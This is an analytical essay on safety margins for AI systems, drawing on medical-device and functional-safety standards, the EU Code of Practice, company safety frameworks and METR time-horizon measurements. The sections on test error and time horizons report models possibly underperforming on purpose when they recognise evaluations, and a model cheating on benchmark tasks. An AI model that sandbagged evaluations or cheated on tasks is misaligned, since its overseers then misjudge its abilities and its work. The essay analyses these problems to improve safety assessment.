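### What testing can establish

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot practically confirm that failures are very rare. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers an aircraft system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. If the system only just met that target, a single copy would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years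 on average.

Engineers had hoped to avoid such tests by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, a few moderately reliable ones make a very reliable system. Butler and Finelli replied that showing this independence would take as much testing as the method was meant to avoid. Experiments had also found that separately written versions tend to fail on the same inputs.

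Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean test record should lead an observer to believe. If the observer has no other evidence, and the program has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and about one chance in 1,000 of running a million. An engineer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours must therefore test the program for a million hours without a failure or have had good reason to trust it before testing.

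Despite both results, testing is still useful for less demanding targets. By the 3/n bound, 30,000 trials without a failure are enough to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, provided the trials resemble real use and nobody changes the program afterwards.

### Stating what the device needs

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, has rules for software of unknown provenance (SOUP). This includes ready-made products, as well as older components without adequate records of their development. *SOUP IEC 62304 Compliance Guide for Medical Device Manufacturers* (Chen, 2026) gives operating systems, hardware drivers, encryption modules and database engines as examples, so almost every device with software contains SOUP.

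According to LIMSWiki's *IEC 62304*, the manufacturer must identify each software component of unknown provenance, document the requirements that apply to it, evaluate its known faults and manage the risks of using it. How much of this work is necessary depends on the software's safety class.

Suppose an infusion pump uses a third-party database. The manufacturer might require the database to return a patient's last dose within one second and never to return another patient's. The manufacturer can then test the few functions the pump relies on and ignore the rest. It also checks which of the database's known faults could cause harm in this pump. A fault that loses records after a power cut probably matters, but one that garbles printed reports may not.

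IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) adds that a device's entire software system cannot count as software of unknown provenance. A manufacturer therefore can't buy a complete program, put its own name on it and use ignorance of how it was made as an excuse.

An insurer could follow most of this procedure with a claims model it bought. It could require, for example, that the model never propose paying for water damage that the policy excludes, and test this on closed claims. Reviewing known faults would be much harder. A database fault is usually described precisely enough to reproduce, but few language model errors are, and the EU's documentation form has no field for them.

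### Assuming that the software fails

The current edition of the standard is the consolidated version that IEC published as *Medical device software* (2015). It sorts software into three safety classes. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device makers, summarises them as follows:

| Class | Worst harm the software could still cause | What the manufacturer must document |
|---|---|---|
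| A | none, or the remaining risk is acceptable | requirements, system tests and release |
| B | injury, but not serious | also the architecture and further verification |
| C | serious injury or death | also the detailed design |

Software that the manufacturer has not classified belongs to class C. Higher classes require more careful development and better records, but not a specific failure rate.

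When choosing the class, the manufacturer must follow a rule quoted by the Johner Institute: "The probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1." The institute complains that manufacturers overlook the accompanying explanation, which limits this assumption to choosing the class. The assumption does not mean that the software will fail every day, or that the manufacturer must use a probability of 1 throughout the rest of its risk analysis.

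Assuming that software will fail does not mean assuming that every failure will harm someone. Medical Device HQ, a training company, separates the probability that a dangerous situation arises from the probability that the situation then leads to harm, and applies the assumption only to the first. In its example, a program recommends one of five drugs, and 1% of patients are allergic to drug A. If a fault makes the program recommend drug A to everyone, 1 patient in 100 receives a drug that triggers the allergy. If the fault makes it choose among the five at random, 1 in 500 does. A manufacturer that assumes failure therefore still has to know something about how the software fails, or plan for the worst case.

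The manufacturer can lower the software's class by adding safeguards outside the software. Suppose a patient can safely receive 10 millilitres of a drug per hour, and the pump's motor can deliver 50. A software fault could then kill the patient, so the software is in class C. If the manufacturer fits a motor that cannot deliver more than 8 millilitres per hour whatever the software commands, the same fault can no longer cause an overdose. This gives a safety factor of 10/8, or 1.25, which the manufacturer can set by knowing only the drug and the motor.

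This safeguard protects only against overdoses. If the patient would die without the drug, a fault that stops the pump is just as dangerous as before, so the software stays in class C until another safeguard protects against that fault.

The safeguard also has to be outside the software system it protects. According to the Johner Institute, a second software system on its own hardware can lower the first system's safety class if it checks the first and steps in when something goes wrong. A monitoring component within the same software system may reduce the risk but cannot lower the class. A person who checks the values can count as an outside safeguard, though the manufacturer usually has to show through usability tests that the check works.

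The draft second edition of IEC 62304 replaces the three classes with two levels. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), Level I essentially corresponds to class A and Level II to classes B and C. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the working group had dealt with almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and was about to issue another. The institute thinks the second edition may be published in 2029. Until then, manufacturers cannot use the draft in place of the published edition to claim conformity, as IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) points out.

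### More redundancy for parts that engineers understand less

IEC 61508 adjusts the safety margin for hardware to how much engineers know about it. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail on up to 1 in 10 demands at SIL 1, 1 in 100 at SIL 2, 1 in 1,000 at SIL 3, and 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4.

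A part is Type A if engineers know all the ways its components can fail, can completely determine how it behaves when faulty, and have enough dependable field data to support its claimed failure rates. Otherwise, it is Type B. Lundteigen counts simple valves and switches as Type A. Controllers are usually Type B, because their software makes it impossible to be certain of every way they can fail.

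The type helps determine how much redundancy a part needs. The standard measures redundancy by hardware fault tolerance, the number of faults the part can suffer and still do its job. The requirement also depends on the safe failure fraction, which is the share of failures that are either harmless or detected in time:

safe failure fraction = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU).

Here λS is the rate of safe failures, λDD the rate of dangerous failures that diagnostics detect, and λDU the rate of dangerous failures that they miss. The table shows the highest level an engineer may claim. The values are the same in the 1999 draft and in Lundteigen's account of the 2010 edition.

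| Safe failure fraction | Type A, tolerance 0 | Type A, tolerance 1 | Type A, tolerance 2 | Type B, tolerance 0 | Type B, tolerance 1 | Type B, tolerance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| above 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

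Suppose a plant needs a pressure sensor for a SIL 2 shutdown. In a billion hours of operation, the sensor has 500 safe failures, 250 dangerous failures that diagnostics detect and 250 that they miss, so its safe failure fraction is 750/1,000, or 75%. That puts it in the second row, where a Type A sensor reaches SIL 2 with a fault tolerance of 0, so one sensor is enough. A Type B sensor with the same failure rates needs a fault tolerance of 1, so the engineers would have to fit, for example, two sensors, either of which can trigger the shutdown.

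In most of the table, knowing less about a device means either adding one extra device or accepting a safety integrity level one step lower. Above 99%, both types have the same limits because almost no dangerous failures go undetected.

These limits apply even if a calculation gives a better result. A single Type B sensor might have a calculated failure probability of 1 in 200, which is within the range for SIL 2, but the engineer could still claim only SIL 1. Lundteigen compares the limits to "brake pads" on trust in such calculations, since optimistic failure rates can make a design look safer than it is. The one-level step resembles the Canadian resistance factors for foundations, but there is less evidence of how its size was chosen. The notes in the 1999 draft give complexity as the reason for the limits and cite no failure records to support a step of exactly one level.

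Lundteigen explains that the 2010 edition also lets a manufacturer with an extensive, documented operating history determine the redundancy without using the types or the safe failure fraction. A third edition is near. According to IEC (2026), voting on its second part closed on 13 November 2026, and the list of significant changes does not mention the Type A and Type B tables.

A language model would meet none of the three conditions for Type A, but an integrator could not compensate by running it twice. Two sensors that each fail independently on 1 demand in 100 will both fail on about 1 in 10,000, but if all the failures come from a fault in shared software, both will fail on 1 in 100.

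Two models from different developers may do better, and the insurer can measure by how much. Suppose each model makes 15 errors on the same 300 closed claims. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 0.75 claims on average (15 × 15 / 300). If both are wrong on six claims, the second model provides much less protection than its own error rate suggests.

### What recent standards do with general-purpose models

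Recent standards leave general-purpose models largely outside these rules. In June, ISO (2026) published guidance on risk management for medical devices that use machine learning, but it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. AI will not be a significant part of the second edition of IEC 62304 either, according to a webinar that Jama Software held with a member of the drafting committee. A device maker that builds in a language model can still apply the general rules for software of unknown provenance, but will find little in these texts about how to adapt them.

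The technical report *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), published in India by the Bureau of Indian Standards, sorts AI technology for industrial systems into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for class III nobody can yet identify sufficient methods. According to the report's introduction, compliance is easier to demonstrate when a known scientific relationship links a model's inputs to its outputs. No such relationship links the text of an insurance claim to the correct payment, so a general-purpose language model would probably belong to class III.

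The draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* covers class I software, and class II software if engineers also follow a supplement, ISO/IEC TS 22440, but does not list class III. Under the draft, safety integrity levels (SILs) can still apply to the hardware that runs any of the three classes, so a computer could be suitable for SIL 3 while the model running on it has no SIL.

The supplement is unfinished. ISO/IEC listed its third part, which contains the worked examples, as a committee draft in April 2026. BSI's published scope includes using a conventional safety function to protect a system that contains AI, the same approach as the motor that limits the pump.

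Older assurance methods assume that an approved system will not change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that applications often depend on models that a third party maintains and may change without notice, and that some unexpected behaviours appear only in tests that resemble real deployment. The problem is older than language models. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of automotive software in which about 40% of the standard safety methods did not apply to machine learning.

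Mohseni and colleagues also report that a complex model's prediction probabilities do not fully represent its uncertainty. If an insurer sends a person only the claims that the model marks as uncertain, the model can therefore make an error on a claim without triggering a review.

### Whether assumed failure is a margin

Assuming that the software will fail replaces a safety margin for the software itself, because the rule credits it with no capacity for a safety factor to reduce. Engineers instead apply the margin to whatever limits the damage, such as the pump motor, where they can calculate it. Hansson's lifeboats work in the same way.

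This gives the insurer something that the foundation and bridge codes could not, which is a starting value. Suppose that it can afford to lose €50,000, that the model pays 100 claims a day, and that staff would notice a complete failure within five days. If every payment is wrong and as large as the limit allows, the limit must be

€50,000 / (100 × 5) = €100.

The calculation uses no error rate, so it remains valid when the developer replaces the model. If staff would notice within one day, the limit rises to €500. But the detection time is an estimate, and a model that overpays slightly on every claim might go unnoticed for months. It would be safer for the payment system to stop after €50,000 of unreviewed payments, whatever the model or the staff do.

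The resulting limit may be too low to be worthwhile, and evidence that the model is reliable cannot raise it. If the insurer assumes that most payments will be correct, it is again relying on an error rate and needs trials and records to support that rate.

Simple external limits also don't protect against some failures. A cap on payments doesn't help a claimant whose valid claim the model rejects, just as a slower motor doesn't help a patient whose pump has stopped.

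## The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice and in AI companies' frameworks

A cap on payments limits the damage without requiring any evidence about the model. Developers of the most advanced models also need to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a company's network, which does require evidence. They test the model and compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards. Because the tests are imperfect, a model may be past the threshold before the results show it. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to leave a safety margin for this.

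### How the idea reached AI

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, proposed that machine learning borrow what he called safety reserves from engineering. A designer usually does not know exactly what conditions a model will meet. Let θ stand for those conditions, R(h, θ) for the average cost of model h's errors under them, and R*(θ) for the lowest cost a designer could have achieved by knowing θ in advance. The equivalent of a safety factor is to choose the model with the smallest value of

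max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ).

The additive version uses the difference instead of the ratio.

Suppose the insurer is choosing between two claims models. In an ordinary week, errors cost €2 per claim with model A, which is the lowest possible, and €2.40 with model B. In the week after a storm, they cost €9 with A and €5 with B, and the lowest possible is €4. At worst, A's cost is 2.25 times the lowest possible and B's is 1.25 times, so the rule selects B even though A is cheaper in most weeks. To apply the rule, the insurer needs storm claims to test on, and the rule covers only conditions that someone has thought to include.

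Varshney wrote about models that do one job, such as diagnosing a disease. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, applied the idea to general-purpose models. They put their catalogue of measures in the public domain so that standards writers could copy from it. One measure is to demonstrate a "margin of safety" between the current model and a plausible version with dangerous capabilities. Developers would track the gap by testing the model on proxy tasks or on parts of the dangerous task. The catalogue cites safety factors of 4 or more for fasteners on critical structures, and notes that engineers who can't use such a large factor may inspect more often or assume worse conditions.

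The comparison with fasteners is limited because engineers measure a bolt's load and strength in the same unit and can pull bolts apart to find the strength, whereas the dangerous version of a model does not exist yet. Progress on the parts of a task is also a poor guide to progress on the whole. Suppose an attack has eight steps and a model completes each with a probability of 0.7. It completes the whole attack about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). If the next version reaches 0.9 on each step, an increase of less than a third, it completes the whole attack about 43% of the time, more than seven times as often.

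### What Measure 4.1 requires

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice* (2025) applies to models with systemic risk. Measure 4.1 requires developers to set out how they decide whether each such risk is acceptable. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers may also take account of estimates of the risk or the model's tendencies. At least one tier must be above the current model's level. Developers may use other criteria only where tiers are unsuitable, and not for the risks that the Code specifies.

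The developer then has to explain how it will use the tiers and justify why using them keeps the risk acceptable. When it applies them, it must include a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk and takes three kinds of uncertainty into account:

- The source of the risk may change, for example because the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because of under-elicitation. The Code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments.
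- The safeguards may fail because someone circumvents, disables or subverts them.

A Eurocode would give each of these its own partial factor. Suppose that a tier begins when a model completes 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and that the current model completes 30%. If later improvements typically raise scores by a factor of 1.2 and better elicitation raises them by 1.5, the developer should plan for 30 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 54% and treat the model as having reached the tier. Without the factors, the model would appear to be well below it. These factors are invented, and the Code provides neither real ones nor a method for deriving them. It also lets developers express a risk estimate in words such as "moderate", to which they can't apply a numerical factor.

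Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it does not, or can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must first take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to give the AI Office details of the margin, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The public gets at most a summary, so an integrator may never learn how large the margin was.

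The insurer could learn little about its claims system from even a generous margin of this kind, because the margin concerns harm to society as a whole. A model that is far from being able to help anyone build a weapon may still approve a claim for water damage that the policy excludes.

### Legal force

Developers that sign the Code commit to Measure 4.1, but the Code's opening section states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The legal duty comes from the Act, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code and describes technical discussions with them as its first tool of choice. If those are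 not enough, it can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards, or have a model restricted or withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Integrators have their own channel for reporting suspected breaches by the developer of a model they build on (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

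The harder problem for the AI Office is deciding when a margin is too small. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) argues that the Office is enforcing against definitions that developers still partly set themselves, including what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that differences in methods, baselines and reporting make developers' biological evaluations hard to compare. Guidance based on the Code has not yet resolved this problem. A template safety framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeats the phrase "appropriate safety margins" in its list of requirements for evaluations.

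### How companies have built in a gap

Anthropic once put a number on its safety margin, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023). The policy committed the company to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better methods. It aimed for tests that would trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test would therefore still be a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, short of that level at the next. This reasoning is sound, but the buffer came from the testing schedule, and nobody had evidence of how much extra compute separates a model that triggers the warning from a dangerous one.

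Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, took a similar approach with early-warning tests, whose pass marks were meant to flag a model that might reach a critical capability before the next round of testing. OpenAI's system cards have described test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or longer runs might bring out more. Readers can't tell from this description how far the results might understate the model's capabilities.

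*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares later versions of the three policies. Anthropic's version 3.2, from April 2026, keeps two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. Unlike earlier versions, it does not specify in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed them. Anthropic has to make "a compelling argument" that the risk has not significantly increased, and the decision about a particular model appears in that model's system card.

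In practice, the companies' main safety margin for biological risk has been to act before they are sure a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic provisionally declared in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower threshold, and kept that position for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its "High" threshold but treated the model as if it did, and later did the same with GPT-5.5. Google DeepMind, by contrast, judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold.

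This resembles the rule that medical device makers must assume their software will fail. A company that cannot rule out a danger adds the safeguards, so it doesn't need to estimate how wrong its tests are. However, this only works for a threshold whose safeguards the company is willing to apply early. Eventually the company has to argue that a model is still below the next threshold, and then the size of the test error matters again.

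The threshold may also change. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic concedes that, on a literal reading of its upper biological threshold, many models already give "significant help". It thinks this reading poorly matches the risk it has in mind and expects to revise the wording. The revision may well be sensible, but nobody can say how far a model is from the threshold until its meaning is settled.

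Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyberattack capabilities, although the company tests for them. Anterola and colleagues compare two models released in April 2026 in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 trials. OpenAI classified the model as High and introduced extra safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy required no response to this result.

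### What a numerical calibration would need

Anterola and colleagues try to replace such differences with common minimum thresholds. For cyberattacks they start from expected harm, which for each kind of attack is

number of attempts per year × chance of success × cost of a successful attack.

They then estimate how much a model would add. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they begin with 50,000 attempts a year costing $4 million per success. They assume that a model like Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts, which succeed 60% of the time:

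0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

Across ten kinds of attack, the harm totals $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public interface. The paper compares this with $1 billion, a figure from California's law on catastrophic AI risk, but only as a rough reference because the law counts the damage from a single incident. To bring the harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut the public's effective access to about 1.5%, reducing the harm by a factor of 68. This is the closest anyone in these debates has come to a calibrated safety factor.

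The factor is only as good as its inputs, and the paper is candid about where they come from.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of cybercrime without AI | $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion | published estimate from surveys and security spending |
| Division of that cost among ten kinds of attack | for example, $100 billion for ransomware and similar attacks on large companies | authors' assumption, fitted to add up to $500 billion |
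| Extra attempts due to AI | 2% to 20% | authors' assumption |
| Success rate of AI-assisted attacks on company networks | 60% | 6 of 10 trials on the simulated network |
| Success rate of other AI-assisted attacks | 0.1% to 30% | authors' assumption |
| Harm remaining if only vetted customers have access | 0.1% to 9% of the harm under public access | authors' assumption |

The 60% success rate is the only input that comes from testing the model, and it has little effect on the result. The paper also includes a second estimate of this rate, 8.4%, calculated by multiplying the chances of completing each stage of an attack. The authors do not resolve the sevenfold difference. Using the lower figure would reduce the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, and a model that never completed the simulated attack would still account for $49.9 billion. Most of the total comes from phishing,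 fraud and other common attacks, for which the authors assumed both the extra attempts and the success rates. A developer could therefore hold back a far more capable model and reduce the required factor only from 68 to 50.

The conclusion about public access is much more robust to this uncertainty than the one about restricted access. Even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the calculated extra harm from public access is $13.6 billion, so the other assumptions would have to be too high by a factor of more than 13 to bring it below $1 billion. The calculation ignores the help that AI gives defenders, but removing all the harm from common attacks would still leave about $18 billion. The estimate for restricted access is $0.32 billion, which is below $1 billion by a factor of only about 3, and it depends on how well identity checks and monitoring keep attackers out. Anterola and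 colleagues offer their figures for this as targets for auditors to check, not as measurements.

For biological weapons, they conclude that they cannot yet set a threshold. There have been too few sophisticated attacks to check experts' estimates against, and no existing test is at once hard enough, independently validated and broad enough to cover the whole process.

### A trigger that errs the other way

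The proposed cyber threshold does not depend on the dollar calculation. A model would trigger extra safeguards once the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate on the simulated attack is above zero. With the interval used in the proposal, a single success is enough. The rule is simple and hard to dispute, but it requires no extra safeguards when the evidence is uncertain, which is the wrong default for a safety margin. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of showing no success in ten trials. An engineer who wanted a margin would instead look at the upper end of the interval, which after ten failures still allows a success rate of up to 26%.

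The proposed threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has a similar problem. Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling of the rate of progress and OpenAI's to a fivefold increase sustained for several months. If Anthropic's doubling lasts a year and "several" means three, the two amount to the same extra progress:

(2 − 1) × 12 months = (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months.

Anterola and colleagues adopt the fivefold version because all three companies' wording allows it. They measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. In the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models improved 2.66 times as fast as in an earlier baseline period. That amounts to about seven months of extra progress, short of the twelve.

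The authors call this threshold conservative, meaning that companies should find it easy to accept. In engineering, by contrast, a conservative rule errs towards safety. The measured acceleration took place before the new model was available to help with research, so progress may already be faster by the time the threshold is crossed. A safety margin would require a threshold that is crossed earlier.

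### How much the tests miss

All these thresholds depend on test scores, which vary with how hard the testers try. On the simulated network, performance rose by up to 59% when testers let models use 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) instead of 10 million, and it showed no sign of levelling off. Anterola and colleagues include the token budget in their threshold because a model that fails at one budget may succeed at a larger one.

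A safety factor of 1.5 would not cover that difference. Each tenfold increase in the token budget adds roughly the same gain, so if the trend continued, a model at the top of that range would score about 2.2 times its original result with a billion tokens. The factor the developer needs therefore depends on how much an attacker will spend, which the developer cannot learn by testing the model.

Testers can raise the budget, but they have less control over a model that recognises the test. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that a model might strategically underperform so that its developer considers it safe to release. They compare this to Volkswagen cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. They also cite evidence that models can give different answers to evaluators who describe themselves as less educated.

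This may already be affecting the results companies rely on. In Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people write biological protocols, scores improved 1.82-fold with Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Opus 4.5, both below the warning level of 2 that the company had set in advance. Its next model, Opus 4.6, appeared slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. Anterola and colleagues point out that recent system cards report growing awareness of being tested, so the model may have deliberately underperformed. But the samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so the whole pattern could be noise. Had Anthropic divided its warning level by a modest safety factor of 1.25, the level would have been 1.6, which Opus 4 had already exceeded.

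### Why a factor covers scatter but not an unknown bias

Noise and holding back call for different responses. Suppose a test measures a dangerous ability correctly on average, but single results scatter around the true value with a coefficient of variation of 20%. On a lognormal curve, multiplying the result by

exp(1.645 × 0.20) = 1.39

gives a figure that the true value exceeds only 5% of the time. This works because repeated tests reveal how large the scatter is.

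Now suppose that the model also shows only half its ability in every test. The developer would need a factor of 1.39 × 2 = 2.78, but the results would look the same as before. Running more tests makes the problem worse, because the developer becomes more confident in a smaller margin. The average of 16 results scatters by only 5%, which seems to justify reducing the factor to 1.09, but the true ability is still twice what the tests show.

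Engineers deal with biases too, but they measure them first, for example by loading beams until they fail. A developer cannot measure the limit of what a model can do in this way. It can compare its first results with those of testers who try harder, but this shows only the minimum size of the error. The error may also change from one model to the next. If newer models are better at recognising tests, a correction based on older ones will be too small.

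The Code's brief reference to the historical accuracy of similar assessments is its most promising basis for setting a safety margin. If developers recorded what they expected of each model before release, and compared it with what users and outside testers later got it to do, they would gradually learn how much their tests underestimate models' abilities. They could use this record to calibrate the margin in Measure 4.1, much as engineers use tests on beams to calibrate a design formula. The record would still miss abilities that nobody had drawn out or reported, and it would grow slowly because only a few models would be added each year.

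An insurer can build this record much faster, because it eventually learns whether a payment was right. Suppose a trial on closed claims predicts errors on 2% of payments, and a careful audit of the first three months finds errors on 3%, which is 1.5 times the prediction. After several model versions, the insurer would know roughly how much its trials underestimate live errors. It could correct for that, then add a factor for the remaining variation between versions. The audit has to cover a random sample of live payments, including those nobody had reason to question.

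## Limiting autonomy by derating a measured time horizon

An insurer needs several model versions to record how far its trials underestimate live errors. Until then, it might derate a capacity that someone else has measured, as engineers do when they run a 3-watt resistor at 2 watts. The closest thing to such a rating for an AI agent is its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The insurer could let the agent work alone on tasks well below its horizon and give longer ones to staff.

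### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. The agent then attempts each task six times, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the probability of success p on a task that takes a human t minutes:

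p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% horizon, and the slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the equation gives the horizon for any success rate:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's horizons at release as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.8.

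A horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people METR times start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new contractor two hours. An agent that handles 100 ten-minute claims has done 100 ten-minute tasks, not one long task, and has had 100 chances to make a mistake.

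### The newest figures

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a result of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

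The reason is a shortage of long tasks. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Another 26 take between 8 and 16 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the suite, reports that people have completed timed attempts at only five of these 31 long tasks. METR estimated the length of the others.

The measured horizon also depends on how METR treats cheating. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to R&D World. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. An integrator that had to pick one should take the lowest, since an agent that cheats has not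 done the task.

METR has since moved to harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. But 16 hours remains a useful example because it is about the longest horizon the earlier suite could support.

### From 50% to 99%

Few integrators could use an agent that fails half the time. To find a limit for a higher success rate, they need to know how the success rate changes as tasks get shorter. Researchers have proposed several curves to describe this relationship.

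The simplest comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Ord assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has already got. This would happen if a task were a long chain of steps and any failed step ruined the whole. Doubling the length of the task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on 50% of one-day tasks would succeed on 25% of two-day tasks. The horizon at p is

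h × ln(p) / ln(0.5),

which for p = 0.99 is about h/70.

METR's own curve is log-logistic, and with a slope of 0.8 it gives about h/310. A third option is the Weibull curve, which in this setting lets the hazard rise or fall as a task goes on:

horizon at p = h × (ln(p) / ln(0.5))^(1/k).

The hazard is constant when the shape k is 1 and falls over time when k is smaller. Published fits for leading models give k between 0.6 and 0.9. At k = 0.7, the 99% horizon is about h/420.

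The table applies all three to a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | Weibull, shape 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 960 minutes | 960 minutes | 960 minutes |
| 80% | 309 minutes | 170 minutes | 190 minutes |
| 90% | 146 minutes | 62 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |

The longest limit is less than twice the shortest at 80%, but about six times the shortest at 99%. The three strength curves for structural parts diverged in the same way.

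An engineer would also object to starting from 16 hours because it is a central estimate. The lower end of the confidence interval, 8.5 hours, is closer to a characteristic value, and using it reduces the three 99% limits to about 7, 1.6 and 1.2 minutes. Even 99% is an undemanding target for a claims system, since a model that handles 100 claims a day at that rate gets one wrong every day on average.

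The derating factor depends as much on the slope as on the choice of curve. GPT-5's two published horizons give a slope of 0.8, but a later refit of the same generation of METR data gives 1.11, which would lower the factor for 99% reliability from about 310 to about 63. Part of the difference probably comes from a statistical mistake that made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow, which METR corrected in March 2026.

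### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks, all very short. Short tasks are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also be more sensitive to choices of method and to faulty tasks. If one task in a hundred has a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent would appear to succeed only 99% of the time.

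METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have risen together. This would help with forecasting progress, but an integrator needs to know how long the 99% horizon is today.

A test in METR's review of its own statistics shows how fragile the 99% horizon is. Models sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy, and the logistic curve can only fit these failures by becoming shallower. The analyst changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this made the model look strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon rose from about 70 minutes to over two hours. Under METR's formula, these figures imply that the 99% horizon would rise from about 20 seconds to about 4 minutes. A few failures on short tasks can therefore change the limit by a factor of ten or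 more.

The data also do not show which curve is right. METR's analyst fitted several curves, leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, and used each fit to predict the results on the omitted family. The Weibull curve and most versions of the logistic curve predicted about equally well.

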